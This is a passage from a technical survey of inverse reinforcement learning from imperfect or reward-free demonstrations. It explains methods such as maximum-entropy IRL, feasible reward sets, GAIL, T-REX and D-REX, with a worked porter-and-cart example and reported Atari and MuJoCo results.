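If every action earns zero reward, every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. The all-zero reward is therefore consistent with any demonstration, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) note in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Other rewards fit too. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, restate an exact description of them from 2021. With discount factor $\gamma$, a reward makes the demonstrator's policy optimal if and only if it has the form

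$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s,a\big] - \zeta(s,a),$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $V$ is some function of the state, and $\zeta$ is never negative and is zero for every action the demonstrator takes. $V$ turns out to be the demonstrator's value function under $r$, and $\zeta(s,a)$ is the loss from taking action $a$ instead of the demonstrator's. The recordings show where $\zeta$ must be zero, but they do not reveal its size elsewhere and say nothing about $V$. Setting both to zero gives the all-zero reward.

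This ambiguity remains even if the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how to remove most of it for demonstrators who randomise in a known way, favouring better actions without always taking the best. The learner can recover the reward up to a constant if it sees such a demonstrator act under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. The proof assumes the learner knows how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions, which is uncertain when the demonstrator makes mistakes.

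### Knowing which features are good

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches the demonstrator's feature totals and therefore the demonstrator's return. Syed and Schapire point out in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that the learner is guaranteed to do almost as well as the demonstrator, but also "almost as badly".

They remove the upper limit by assuming that the designer knows the sign of each feature, so that more of a feature is never worse. The weights $w$ are then non-negative, and Syed and Schapire scale them to add up to 1. The learner looks for the mixture of policies $\psi$ that solves

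$$v^* = \max_{\psi}\,\min_{w}\;\big[w\cdot\mu(\psi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_D)\big],$$

where $\mu$ again contains the expected feature totals. This is a two-player game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst beside the demonstrator. The value $v^*$ cannot be negative. For any fixed weights, some policy does at least as well as the demonstrator, and von Neumann's minimax theorem makes the order of play irrelevant. With enough recordings and iterations, the learner's return is at least the demonstrator's plus $v^*$, minus a small error.

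Suppose the cart has two features, the freshness of the sample and the battery charge left on arrival. The tunnel scores 1 and 0.9 on them, and the courtyard 0.4 and 0.5. A porter who alternates between the two routes averages 0.7 on both features. Always taking the tunnel gains 0.3 on freshness and 0.2 on charge, so $v^* = 0.2$, and the cart outperforms the porter by at least that much whichever feature matters more. Now replace battery charge with smoothness of ride, on which the tunnel scores 0.4 and the courtyard 1. Any gain in freshness then brings an equal loss of smoothness, so $v^*$ is zero and the learner can guarantee no more than matching the porter, which it can do by alternating too.

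The algorithm also goes back to mimicking the demonstrator if the designer does not know a feature's sign and includes both the feature and its negative, because every gain on one is then a loss on the other.

Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with Abbeel and Ng's in a driving simulator, using features that marked speed as good and collisions and driving on the grass as bad. One demonstrator drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced that rate, while Syed and Schapire's drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A deliberately bad demonstrator drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and often left the road. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm copied this behaviour, while Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed without hitting a car or touching the grass. A version of their algorithm given no demonstrations got the same results as the one given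 the bad driver's demonstrations, so the improvement over that driver came from the designer's knowledge of the features, with no visible contribution from the demonstrations.

### Mistakes as noise

Ziebart and colleagues assume instead that the demonstrator's mistakes are random and that costly ones are rare. Many distributions over paths match the demonstrator's feature totals, and they choose the one with the highest entropy, which expresses no preferences beyond those totals. In an environment without randomness, the probability of a path $\tau$ with total reward $R(\tau)$ is then

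$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{R(\tau')}}.$$

Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by $e$, about 2.72. The learner chooses the reward weights that make the recorded paths most probable. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles random environments properly. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

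Take again the porter who uses the tunnel on 80% of trips and scores 88. The model gives

$$\frac{P(\text{tunnel})}{P(\text{courtyard})} = e^{\,r_T - r_C} = \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 4, \qquad r_T - r_C = \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

If the learner samples routes from the fitted distribution, it takes the tunnel 80% of the time and also scores 88. In general, the fitted distribution has the demonstrator's feature totals and therefore the demonstrator's return. The gain comes from using the inferred reward to plan, because any positive difference makes the tunnel the best choice on every trip, for a score of 100. (The 1.39 is not in points. A careful porter who sees little difference between the routes and a careless one who sees a large difference can produce the same recordings.)

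But a clone that picks its most likely action also takes the tunnel every time, so IRL has done no better than counting at a fork that appears in the recordings. IRL can do better when the cart reaches states that the recordings do not cover, or when the environment changes. If builders rearrange the junction so that the left turn leads to the courtyard instead of the tunnel, the clone still turns left, while a program with an inferred reward for each route and an up-to-date map turns right. Abbeel and Ng wanted to learn rewards because reinforcement learning treats the reward as the most transferable description of a task.

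If the porter takes the courtyard on 60% of trips, the inferred difference is $\ln(0.4/0.6)$, or about −0.41, and both programs always take the courtyard. They score 40, whereas the porter scored 64, as would a clone that reproduced the porter's frequencies. A program with the wrong sign for this difference also makes the same mistake at every new junction.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on more than 100,000 miles of GPS recordings from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They modelled the city as over 300,000 road segments and described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips not used in training, the method's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 72.4% for a model that chose the fastest route and 77.7% for the best competing IRL method. These figures measure how well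 the method predicted what drivers did, not whether it found better routes.

### Separating goals from biases

The noise model cannot represent a porter who wrongly believes that the tunnel floods in the rain. This porter takes the courtyard on every wet day, and fitting the model to these consistent choices yields a strong preference for the courtyard in the rain. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observation can correct such an error without further assumptions.

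They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases and false beliefs. The learner knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly and looks for a pair with $p(R) = \pi$. Such a planner exists for any reward, because it can ignore the reward and output $\pi$. At least four explanations fit the porter's recordings exactly.

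| What the porter wants | How the porter plans |
|---|---|
| The tunnel in all weather | Chooses well, but believes that rain floods the tunnel |
| The tunnel when dry, the courtyard when wet | Chooses perfectly |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit |
| The courtyard when dry, the tunnel when wet | Always chooses the worst route |

If a learner treats every reward function as possible, then whatever policy it follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. At the fork, choosing by coin toss keeps the worst-case loss to exactly half.

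Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They prove that, in any reasonable programming language, the last three explanations in the table are among the simplest that fit, because a short program can build each of them from the policy. They also argue that the explanation people would find sensible is more complicated, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. This second claim is a conjecture, supported by the long failure to find a simple theory of human irrationality.

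A second proof does not depend on the conjecture. Given any planner and reward that fit a person's behaviour, one can negate the reward and change the planner so that it flips the sign of any reward before acting on it. The reversed pair produces the same behaviour, and its program is at most slightly longer. So even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, a preference for simplicity could not reliably distinguish it from the reversed one.

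Watching the porter in more hospitals does not help either, because the planner can still vary in any way that fits the porter's behaviour. This is consistent with Cao and colleagues' result because they fix the planner in advance.

One response is to model particular biases. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and an excessive preference for immediate rewards. Chris Cundy and Daniel Filan did the same for biases that arise when people break a plan into sub-plans. A 2019 conference submission instead describes learning the planner from behaviour, starting with a noisily rational planner and adapting it to fit a systematically irrational demonstrator. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try.

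Each of these methods adds an assumption that cannot be tested against the recordings. For example, a designer could assume that the value of a fresh blood sample does not depend on the weather. That would leave only the first and third explanations in the table and their reversals. Assuming also that the porter is roughly competent would leave only the first. But if the tunnel does flood, a cart designed with these assumptions will drive into the water. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of this kind can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence. They also observe that people often agree about what someone else wants and where that person is being irrational, and conclude that people must share assumptions of this sort.

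### Keeping every reward that fits

A learner can keep every reward consistent with the recordings and with a stated assumption about their quality, rather than choosing one. These rewards form the feasible reward set. Poiani and colleagues study this set when there is one optimal demonstrator and additional suboptimal ones. The learner knows that, from any starting state, the expected return of suboptimal demonstrator $i$ is at most $\xi_i$ below the optimum.

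Suppose one porter always takes the tunnel and is known to be optimal, while another always takes the courtyard and is known to lose at most $\xi$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner can conclude that

$$0 \;\le\; r_T - r_C \;\le\; \xi.$$

The left inequality comes from the optimal porter and the right one from the other porter. A limit of 0.6 leaves 84% of the reward pairs that the optimal porter alone allows, and a limit of 0.1 leaves 19%. A suboptimal demonstrator is therefore most informative when they behave very differently from the optimal one but do almost as well. They add nothing if they behave identically to the optimal one or if the limit is very loose.

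When a demonstrator makes a mistake only some of the time, the limit on how bad that mistake can be is looser. In general, $\zeta(s,a)$ is at most $\xi_i$ divided by the expected number of times demonstrator $i$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. If a porter uses the courtyard on half of the trips and loses at most 30 points per trip on average, the courtyard is at most $30/0.5 = 60$ points worse than the tunnel.

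In this setting the optimal demonstrator already shows the best route, so the suboptimal ones only help to measure how much worse the alternatives are. That matters if conditions change, for instance if carts start to break down in the tunnel and the learner has to decide how much risk is worth taking. Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating this smaller set takes at least as many samples as ordinary IRL, and can take many more if the suboptimal demonstrators rarely choose some of their actions. Their algorithm also must be able to query every demonstrator for an action in any state, which is impossible with ordinary recordings.

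### Removing the optimal demonstrator

Kim and colleagues drop the optimal demonstrator and keep only the limits. They describe a policy by its occupancy $d(s,a)$, the discounted share of time it spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, so that its normalised return is $r \cdot d$. A reward is feasible if, for every demonstrator $k$ with declared limit $\epsilon_k$,

$$\max_{d}\; r\cdot d \;-\; r\cdot d_k \;\le\; \epsilon_k.$$

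A reward is feasible if, under it, no demonstrator falls further short of the best policy than their limit allows. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of feasible rewards. The constraint is equivalent to a set of linear inequalities, so standard software can search this set when the environment is small and known. To fix the scale, rewards are non-negative and add up to 1 over all states and actions.

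On this scale, the tunnel is worth 0.714 and the courtyard 0.286, a difference of 0.429. The porter who uses the tunnel on 80% of trips has a gap of $0.2 \times 0.429$, or 0.086. If the declared limit is also 0.086, the tunnel can be better by up to 0.429, but the courtyard can still be better by up to $0.086/0.8$, or 0.107. The limit therefore rules out a strong preference for the courtyard but doesn't show which route is better. Adding more demonstrators of this kind cannot show it either, because as long as every limit is above zero, a nearly flat reward that slightly favours the courtyard satisfies all of them.

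Kim and colleagues measure the remaining error by $G$, the largest gap of the truly optimal policy $d^*$ under any feasible reward. In the example, $G$ is 0.107. Both of their recovery theorems assume that the declared limits are high enough not to exclude the rewards the learner is meant to recover.

The closeness theorem states that

$$G \;\le\; \min_{(d,\epsilon)}\;\big\{\lVert d - d^*\rVert_1 + \epsilon\big\},$$

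where $(d,\epsilon)$ ranges over weighted averages of the demonstrators and their limits. If some mixture of demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small limit, few wrong rewards survive. For the single porter the theorem gives $0.4 + 0.086 = 0.486$, well above the actual 0.107.

The coverage theorem does not require anyone to be close to optimal. It guarantees $G \le \delta$ if the demonstrators can expose every reward $\tilde r$ under which the optimal policy has a gap of more than $\delta$. To expose $\tilde r$, there must be a demonstrator $k$ and a reward $r'$, under which $d^*$ is optimal, that meet two conditions:

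- Under $r'$, the demonstrator's gap is within $\delta$ of the declared limit.
- The optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator is larger under $\tilde r$ than under $r'$.

Under $\tilde r$, the demonstrator's gap equals the optimal policy's gap plus the optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator. The optimal policy's gap exceeds $\delta$ and its lead exceeds $\epsilon_k - \delta$, so the demonstrator's gap exceeds $\epsilon_k$ and the constraint rules out $\tilde r$.

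These conditions are demanding because the declared limit has to be nearly exact and the optimal policy has to outperform some demonstrator even under the wrong reward. The optimal policy can never do this at a fork with two routes, because always taking the tunnel is the worst possible policy under any reward that favours the courtyard. In larger environments, reversing the true reward also makes the optimal policy the worst one, so the theorem cannot guarantee a $\delta$ smaller than the optimal policy's gap under that reversed reward. Kim and colleagues say their theory gives conditions for exact recovery, but the nearly flat rewards make exact recovery impossible when every limit is positive.

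The learner must still choose one reward from the set, which always includes a completely flat reward. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most separates the average demonstrator from a baseline policy, which they assume is much worse than the demonstrators.

### Where maximum entropy and rankings fail

Kim and colleagues also construct cases where the closeness theorem gives a small error but other methods go wrong. Maximum-entropy IRL can fail because bad demonstrators can together outweigh a good one. Suppose one porter takes the tunnel on 99% of trips and has a limit of 0.01, while three others always take the courtyard and have a limit of 1, which constrains nothing. If the noise model treats all four as equally reliable, with a noise setting of 1, the most likely reward function assigns all the reward to the courtyard. If the bad porters are given a noisier setting, it just takes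 more of them to outweigh the good one. Under the feasible-set constraint, the courtyard can be better than the tunnel by at most about 0.01, however many bad porters there are.

That small error does not guarantee a good policy. Kim and colleagues suggest a uniformly random baseline when no natural one is available. A random cart would use the tunnel on half of its trips, but the four porters together use it on only a quarter. The selection rule would therefore choose the feasible reward that favours the courtyard by 0.01, and a cart that optimised this reward would always take the courtyard. The random baseline violates the assumption that the baseline is worse than the demonstrators, but a designer without rewards might not know that. If the baseline always took the courtyard, the same rule would choose a reward that favours the tunnel.

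Ranking methods, which learn a reward from judgements about which recordings are better, can fail even when one of the demonstrators is optimal. In a cart version of the paper's example, one porter always takes the tunnel, two almost always take the courtyard, and a fourth drives onto the lawn. The ranking correctly places each of the first three porters above the fourth, but does not compare the tunnel with the courtyard. Two of the three comparisons favour the courtyard over the lawn, so the reward function that best fits the comparisons assigns all the reward to the courtyard and none to the tunnel.

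### Tests with portals and arithmetic tools

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that each move the learner from one square to another. The optimal policy takes the right action at every portal entrance. Each demonstrator knows the right action at only some entrances and otherwise walks to the goal as if the portals were not there. The learner received 100 recordings of 40 steps from each demonstrator. The table gives the optimal policy's average gap under the learned reward over 20 random maps, so lower is better.

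| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the upper two rows, the twentieth demonstrator is optimal. The lower rows are more relevant to imperfect demonstrations because every demonstrator there still performs poorly and only their combined coverage improves. The added coverage barely helped maximum entropy but removed most of the feasible-set method's error.

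A flat reward would get a perfect score of zero on this measure, because every policy is optimal under it. The selection rule is meant to exclude flat rewards, but the measure still does not show how well a policy trained on the learned reward would perform. The comparison also used a simple form of maximum entropy, with the same fixed noise setting for every demonstrator.

The second test used a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which learned to score answers to arithmetic questions. A correct answer was a list of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The experimenters checked how often the model scored a fully correct answer above a copy with one wrong tool name, which guessing would achieve half the time. The feasible-set method succeeded in 64% of cases with one demonstrator and 75% with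 all five, while maximum entropy averaged 32%.

Maximum entropy did worse than chance because it learned to favour what the demonstrators wrote most often. The feasible-set method also had a baseline answer that used "unknown" on every line, which showed the model what a mistake looked like. Recordings of people rarely come with errors marked so clearly. The test also only scored answers and did not train a model to write them.

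### Where the limits would come from

In both experiments, Kim and colleagues set the limit to 0.1 for every demonstrator, even though some knew one portal and others knew nearly all. The experiments therefore show that the method can work with a rough common value, but they do not test limits matched to each demonstrator's skill.

When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues recommend starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data and how badly the learned reward violates the constraints. The violations can be computed from the recordings, but measuring performance requires some way to tell good behaviour from bad. They leave better ways of choosing the limits to future work. A supervisor might also judge that a porter is about 10% worse than the best, but converting that percentage into a limit requires knowing the rewards, because the limit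 refers to rewards that add up to 1 over every state and action.

Poiani and colleagues give the example of racing drivers, from amateurs to professionals, whose relative skill a team would know. Teams know this largely from lap times, which are a score. Similarly, the laboratory could estimate each porter's limit from the average freshness of the samples they deliver. This would take far less measurement than recording a reward for every trip, but the demonstrations would no longer be entirely free of rewards.

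With such averages, the laboratory could also compare the porters directly. Kim and colleagues show how to add a constraint that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least a given margin. If the margin is positive, this constraint excludes the flat reward. For example, if the porter who uses the tunnel on 80% of trips delivers fresher samples than the one who uses it on 40%, and only the route matters, then the tunnel must be better, which upper limits alone could not establish.

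## Simulator experiments in which no reward is given

In a simulator, experimenters can hide the reward from the learner during training and use it afterwards to measure the learner's performance. Most experiments use Atari video games, where the reward is the score, or MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed robots learn to run. The demonstrators are usually programs that the experimenters trained with the true reward, often stopping early so that the programs would still make mistakes. The learner can still be given other information about the quality of the demonstrations, such as a ranking or a small set known to be good.

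### Matching the demonstrator with GAIL

Early IRL algorithms solve a complete reinforcement learning problem every time they revise their guess at the reward. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which Ho and Ermon introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), instead updates the reward and the policy together in small steps. It trains a policy and a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that a recorded state and action came from the learner and not from the demonstrator. Each round has three steps:

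1. The learner runs its current policy in the simulator and records the states and actions.
2. The discriminator takes a training step that raises $\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_D}[\log(1-D(s,a))]$, which makes it better at telling the two sets of recordings apart.
3. The policy takes a reinforcement learning step with $-\log D(s,a)$ as the reward, which is highest where the learner's behaviour looks most like the demonstrator's.

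GAIL can correct mistakes that cloning cannot, because its discriminator also scores states that only the learner reaches. The porter never drives on the lawn, so a cart on the lawn gets a $D$ close to 1 and a reward close to zero, and the policy learns to stay off it.

The same mechanism keeps the learner from outperforming the demonstrator. For a given policy, the best discriminator is the learner's frequency divided by the sum of the two frequencies. Suppose the porter uses the tunnel on half of the trips and the cart currently uses it on 80%. Then

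$$D(\text{tunnel}) = \frac{0.8}{0.8+0.5} \approx 0.62, \qquad D(\text{courtyard}) = \frac{0.2}{0.2+0.5} \approx 0.29.$$

The rewards are 0.49 for the tunnel and 1.25 for the courtyard, so the cart shifts towards the courtyard until it alternates between the two as the porter does. Its score falls from 88 to 70.

Ho and Ermon prove that if maximum-entropy IRL can choose any reward function, reinforcement learning on that reward reproduces exactly how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state. GAIL approximates this by minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's distribution of states and actions and the demonstrator's, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

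"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested GAIL on nine control tasks, using demonstrators trained on the true reward. On most of the MuJoCo tasks, GAIL reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance with every amount of data tested. On the hardest, a simulated humanoid, it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data, while behaviour cloning never exceeded 60%. Cloning needed less data than GAIL on only one task, in which a robot arm reaches for a target. GAIL's disadvantage was that it needed about as much practice in the simulator as the demonstrators had needed to learn the tasks from the true reward. The results show that GAIL imitates good demonstrators well, but the experiments did not test it with flawed demonstrations.

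### Learning a reward from rankings with T-REX

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, look for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Their method, T-REX, starts from a list of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A neural network assigns a reward $r_\theta(s)$ to each state, and training adjusts it until better demonstrations have higher totals. If $T_b$ and $T_w$ are the network's totals for the better and the worse demonstration in a pair, the loss for that pair is

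$$-\log \frac{e^{T_b}}{e^{T_b} + e^{T_w}},$$

and training minimises the sum over all pairs. The fraction is the predicted probability that the higher-ranked demonstration is the better one. If the network gives the better demonstration a total of 2 and the worse one a total of 1, this probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the totals are the other way round, the loss is 1.31. The all-zero reward, which fits any demonstration in ordinary IRL, predicts a probability of one half for every pair and has a loss of 0.69, so training moves away from it.

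Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, which is too few to train a network on video images. T-REX therefore trains on thousands of pairs of short fragments, 50 to 100 observations long in most of the Atari games. Each fragment takes the rank of the demonstration it came from. Some of these labels are wrong, since a poor player can play well for a few seconds. In the Atari games, T-REX also chooses pairs so that the fragment from the better demonstration never starts earlier than the other. This avoids comparing the late stages of a poor game with the opening of a good one, and encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses.

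T-REX holds its learned reward fixed and trains a policy on it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In the MuJoCo tasks, Brown and colleagues also included the simulator's usual penalty for using too much force, which is a small hand-written part of the reward. The robots did not learn to move forward from this penalty alone.

### The Atari results

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 episodes played by PPO agents at different stages of training and ranked the episodes by true score. They compared T-REX with GAIL and with cloning from observation, a form of behaviour cloning that has to infer the demonstrator's actions from the images.

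| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Cloning from observation | GAIL | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 568 | 355.5 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 13 | 0.28 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 8 | 0.28 | 586.8 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −21 | −21 | −2.0 |
| Q*bert | 627 | 800 | 150 | 0 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | 373.3 | 600 | 0 | 0 | 747.3 |
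| Space Invaders | 332.9 | 600 | 88 | 370.2 | 1,032.5 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, while cloning from observation scored below the average demonstration in all of them. These results use average scores from the best of three training runs, and someone without the true score could not have known which run was best.

In five of the games, the learned reward also gave accurate predictions for episodes that were much better than any demonstration. It was less accurate in Pong, Hero and Q\*bert. In Pong, it favoured long games without a clear winner. In Hero, a maze game with several objectives, the policy never scored a point.

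T-REX achieved its highest score relative to the demonstrations on Q\*bert, even though the learned reward predicted true scores poorly. The policy had learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. This result is therefore weak evidence that T-REX inferred what the demonstrator was trying to do.

In the MuJoCo tasks, T-REX's success varied with the robot. With the 24 worst demonstrations of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the agent trained with T-REX travelled a distance of 143, compared with 90 for the best demonstration and 199 for an agent trained on the true reward. With 40 demonstrations of the four-legged Ant, the T-REX agent travelled 7, compared with 55 for the best demonstration.

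### Where the rankings came from

Ranking demonstrations by their true return is a weak form of reward labelling. A ranking of 12 episodes picks one of about 479 million possible orders, or 29 bits of information. This is far less than a score for every frame would provide, but demonstrations without rewards don't include it.

Brown and colleagues also tried rankings from people. They showed pairs of the Atari episodes to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and asked which player had done better. They collected six answers for each pair, used the most common one and dropped pairs without a clear preference. The paper's main text reports that the resulting rankings were between 63% and 88% accurate, although its appendix gives 58.6% for Enduro. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. With these rankings, its score fell from 587 to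 almost zero in Enduro but rose from 32,346 to 66,082 in Q\*bert. Less accurate rankings are unlikely to have produced a better reward function, which is another reason to discount the Q\*bert scores.

A third source of rankings was the order in which the PPO agent produced the MuJoCo demonstrations during training. This required no one to judge the episodes, but it relied on the agent improving over time. For HalfCheetah, policies trained with T-REX on three sets of demonstrations travelled distances of 51, 55 and 155 with this ranking, compared with 47, 62 and 143 with the true ranking. The method could work for recordings of a person learning a task, if the person keeps improving.

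One experiment used recordings of human novices playing five Atari games as demonstrations. T-REX beat the best novice at Q\*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600, and 551 in Ms Pacman, below the novices' average of 818. The demonstrations were again ranked by their true scores, so the experiment tested T-REX on human mistakes but still relied on reward information.

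### Making rankings out of noise with D-REX

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, replace the ranking with an assumption that adding noise to a cloned policy makes it perform worse. Their method, D-REX, first clones the demonstrator. It then runs the clone many times while replacing a fraction $\epsilon$ of its actions with random ones, using several values of $\epsilon$ from almost none to all. D-REX ranks episodes with less noise above those with more, and T-REX learns a reward from this ranking. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy for that reward.

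For example, if random steering puts the cart on the lawn, the lawn appears mostly in low-ranked episodes and gets a low reward. Features that are equally common at every noise level have no effect on the ranking, so the network can ignore them. The learned reward may then favour trips that are smoother or faster than any the demonstrator made.

The paper also gives a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, and that the learned reward differs from the true reward by at most $e$ in any state. The learner is certain to outperform the demonstrator if

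$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_D) \;>\; \Delta_\Phi + \frac{2e}{1-\gamma}.$$

The left side is the demonstrator's suboptimality gap. $\Delta_\Phi$ is the largest difference between the best policy and the learner's policy in the expected discounted total of any feature, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The second term arises because an error of $e$ at every step adds up to at most $e/(1-\gamma)$ over an episode, and the error may make the best policy look worse and the learner's policy look better.

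With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward error of 0.01, the second term is $0.02/0.01 = 2$. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so a gap of 2 is small. A reward error of 0.1 would raise the term to 20. The first term can be dropped if reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the learned reward, because that policy does at least as well as $\pi^*$ under the learned reward.

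For a given reward error, the condition is easiest to meet with a poor demonstrator, since there is more room for improvement. But a poor demonstrator may well lead to a larger error. Reward-free demonstrations are not enough to check the condition, because both the gap and the error depend on the true reward.

If each comparison in a ranking eliminates a random half of the remaining candidate rewards, seven comparisons are enough to remove 99% of them. The comparisons in D-REX are far from random because they all come from degraded versions of one cloned policy, so thousands of them can repeat the same information.

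### How D-REX performed

Brown, Goo and Niekum again used partly trained PPO agents as demonstrators. D-REX received one demonstration for each MuJoCo task and ten for each Atari game. To check whether D-REX had learned more than a bonus for staying alive, they also trained Atari agents with a reward of 1 at every step.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | Cloning | GAIL | Reward of 1 per step |
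|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029.1 | 1,167.9 | 2,072.0 | 943.8 | 2,700.2 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 187.7 | 972.9 | −115.9 | 85.2 | – |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220.0 | 1,268.6 | 1,778.0 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 247.9 | 83.4 | 62.4 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,543.8 | 1,013.8 | 737.5 | 17,073.8 |
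| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801.0 | 530.0 | 554.0 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 1,122.5 | 426.5 | 364.8 | 624.0 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks without using human rankings or true scores, though, as with T-REX, the table reports the best of three training runs. Ordinary cloning, which is trained on the demonstrator's actions, stayed fairly close to the demonstrator's average in most of the games. The very low scores for cloning in the T-REX experiments are therefore probably due in part to the missing actions and the mixture of good and bad players.

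D-REX's successes in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert are less convincing, because an agent that learned nothing from the demonstrations and only tried to survive also beat the best demonstration (last column). The results in Enduro and Seaquest are more convincing, because an agent can prolong those games indefinitely by doing nothing. The HalfCheetah result is also more convincing, because every episode has the same length.

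The same issue may explain why GAIL's return on Hopper was more than twice the demonstrator's, even though GAIL is designed only to match the demonstrator. GAIL's reward, $-\log D$, is positive at every step, so it favours longer episodes whatever the demonstrations contain. This helps in Hopper because much of the task is keeping a one-legged robot upright.

### Does more noise mean worse behaviour?

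D-REX depends on the assumption that its noisier episodes are worse. When Brown, Goo and Niekum plotted the clones' true returns against the noise level, the average return fell almost steadily in the tasks they tested. They also offer a theoretical argument. Suppose the clone chooses the right action with probability $\beta$ in every state and there are many possible actions, so that a random one is almost always wrong. Over $H$ steps, the expected number of wrong actions is then

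$$H\,\big(1-\beta(1-\epsilon)\big).$$

With $\beta = 0.6$ and 100 steps, this rises from 40 without noise to 70 at $\epsilon = 0.5$ and 100 at $\epsilon = 1$.

If there are only $k$ possible actions, noise increases the number of mistakes only when $\beta$ is greater than $1/k$, meaning that the clone does better than random choice. This may hold on average over an episode but fail in the states that matter most. A porter who wrongly believes that the tunnel floods always takes the courtyard, so at the fork $\beta$ is zero. If noise affects only the choice of route, the clone's expected return is

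$$40(1-\epsilon) + 70\epsilon = 40 + 30\epsilon,$$

which increases with noise. D-REX would rank the episodes in the wrong order and learn to prefer the courtyard.

Noise in the steering would hide this problem without solving it. More noise would send more carts onto the lawn, so the average return could fall as the assumption requires. But the tunnel would still appear only in noisy, low-ranked episodes, so the learned reward would probably penalise it. A plot of return against noise can therefore show the expected decline even though the learned reward repeats the porter's error. D-REX is better suited to a porter who chooses the right route but steers unsteadily.

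Even in the simulator, the assumption was not enough on its own. In most of the Atari games, a clone without noise often got stuck. In Breakout, for example, it sometimes never launched a new ball after missing one. The experimenters therefore used 2% noise as their lowest level. They also added four recordings of a player who did nothing and ranked them last, because without them some agents learned to sit at the start screen and collect small rewards. They acknowledge that this adds some knowledge about the task, namely that doing nothing is worse than trying. For the MuJoCo tasks, they discarded pairs of synthetic episodes whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which made reward learning more stable.

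### Weighting recordings of mixed quality

A different approach keeps cloning but gives some recordings more influence than others. Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, describe several such methods with one formula,

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[-f(s,a)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the weight of a recorded action. Ordinary cloning gives every action a weight of 1. The methods differ mainly in how they decide which actions deserve more.

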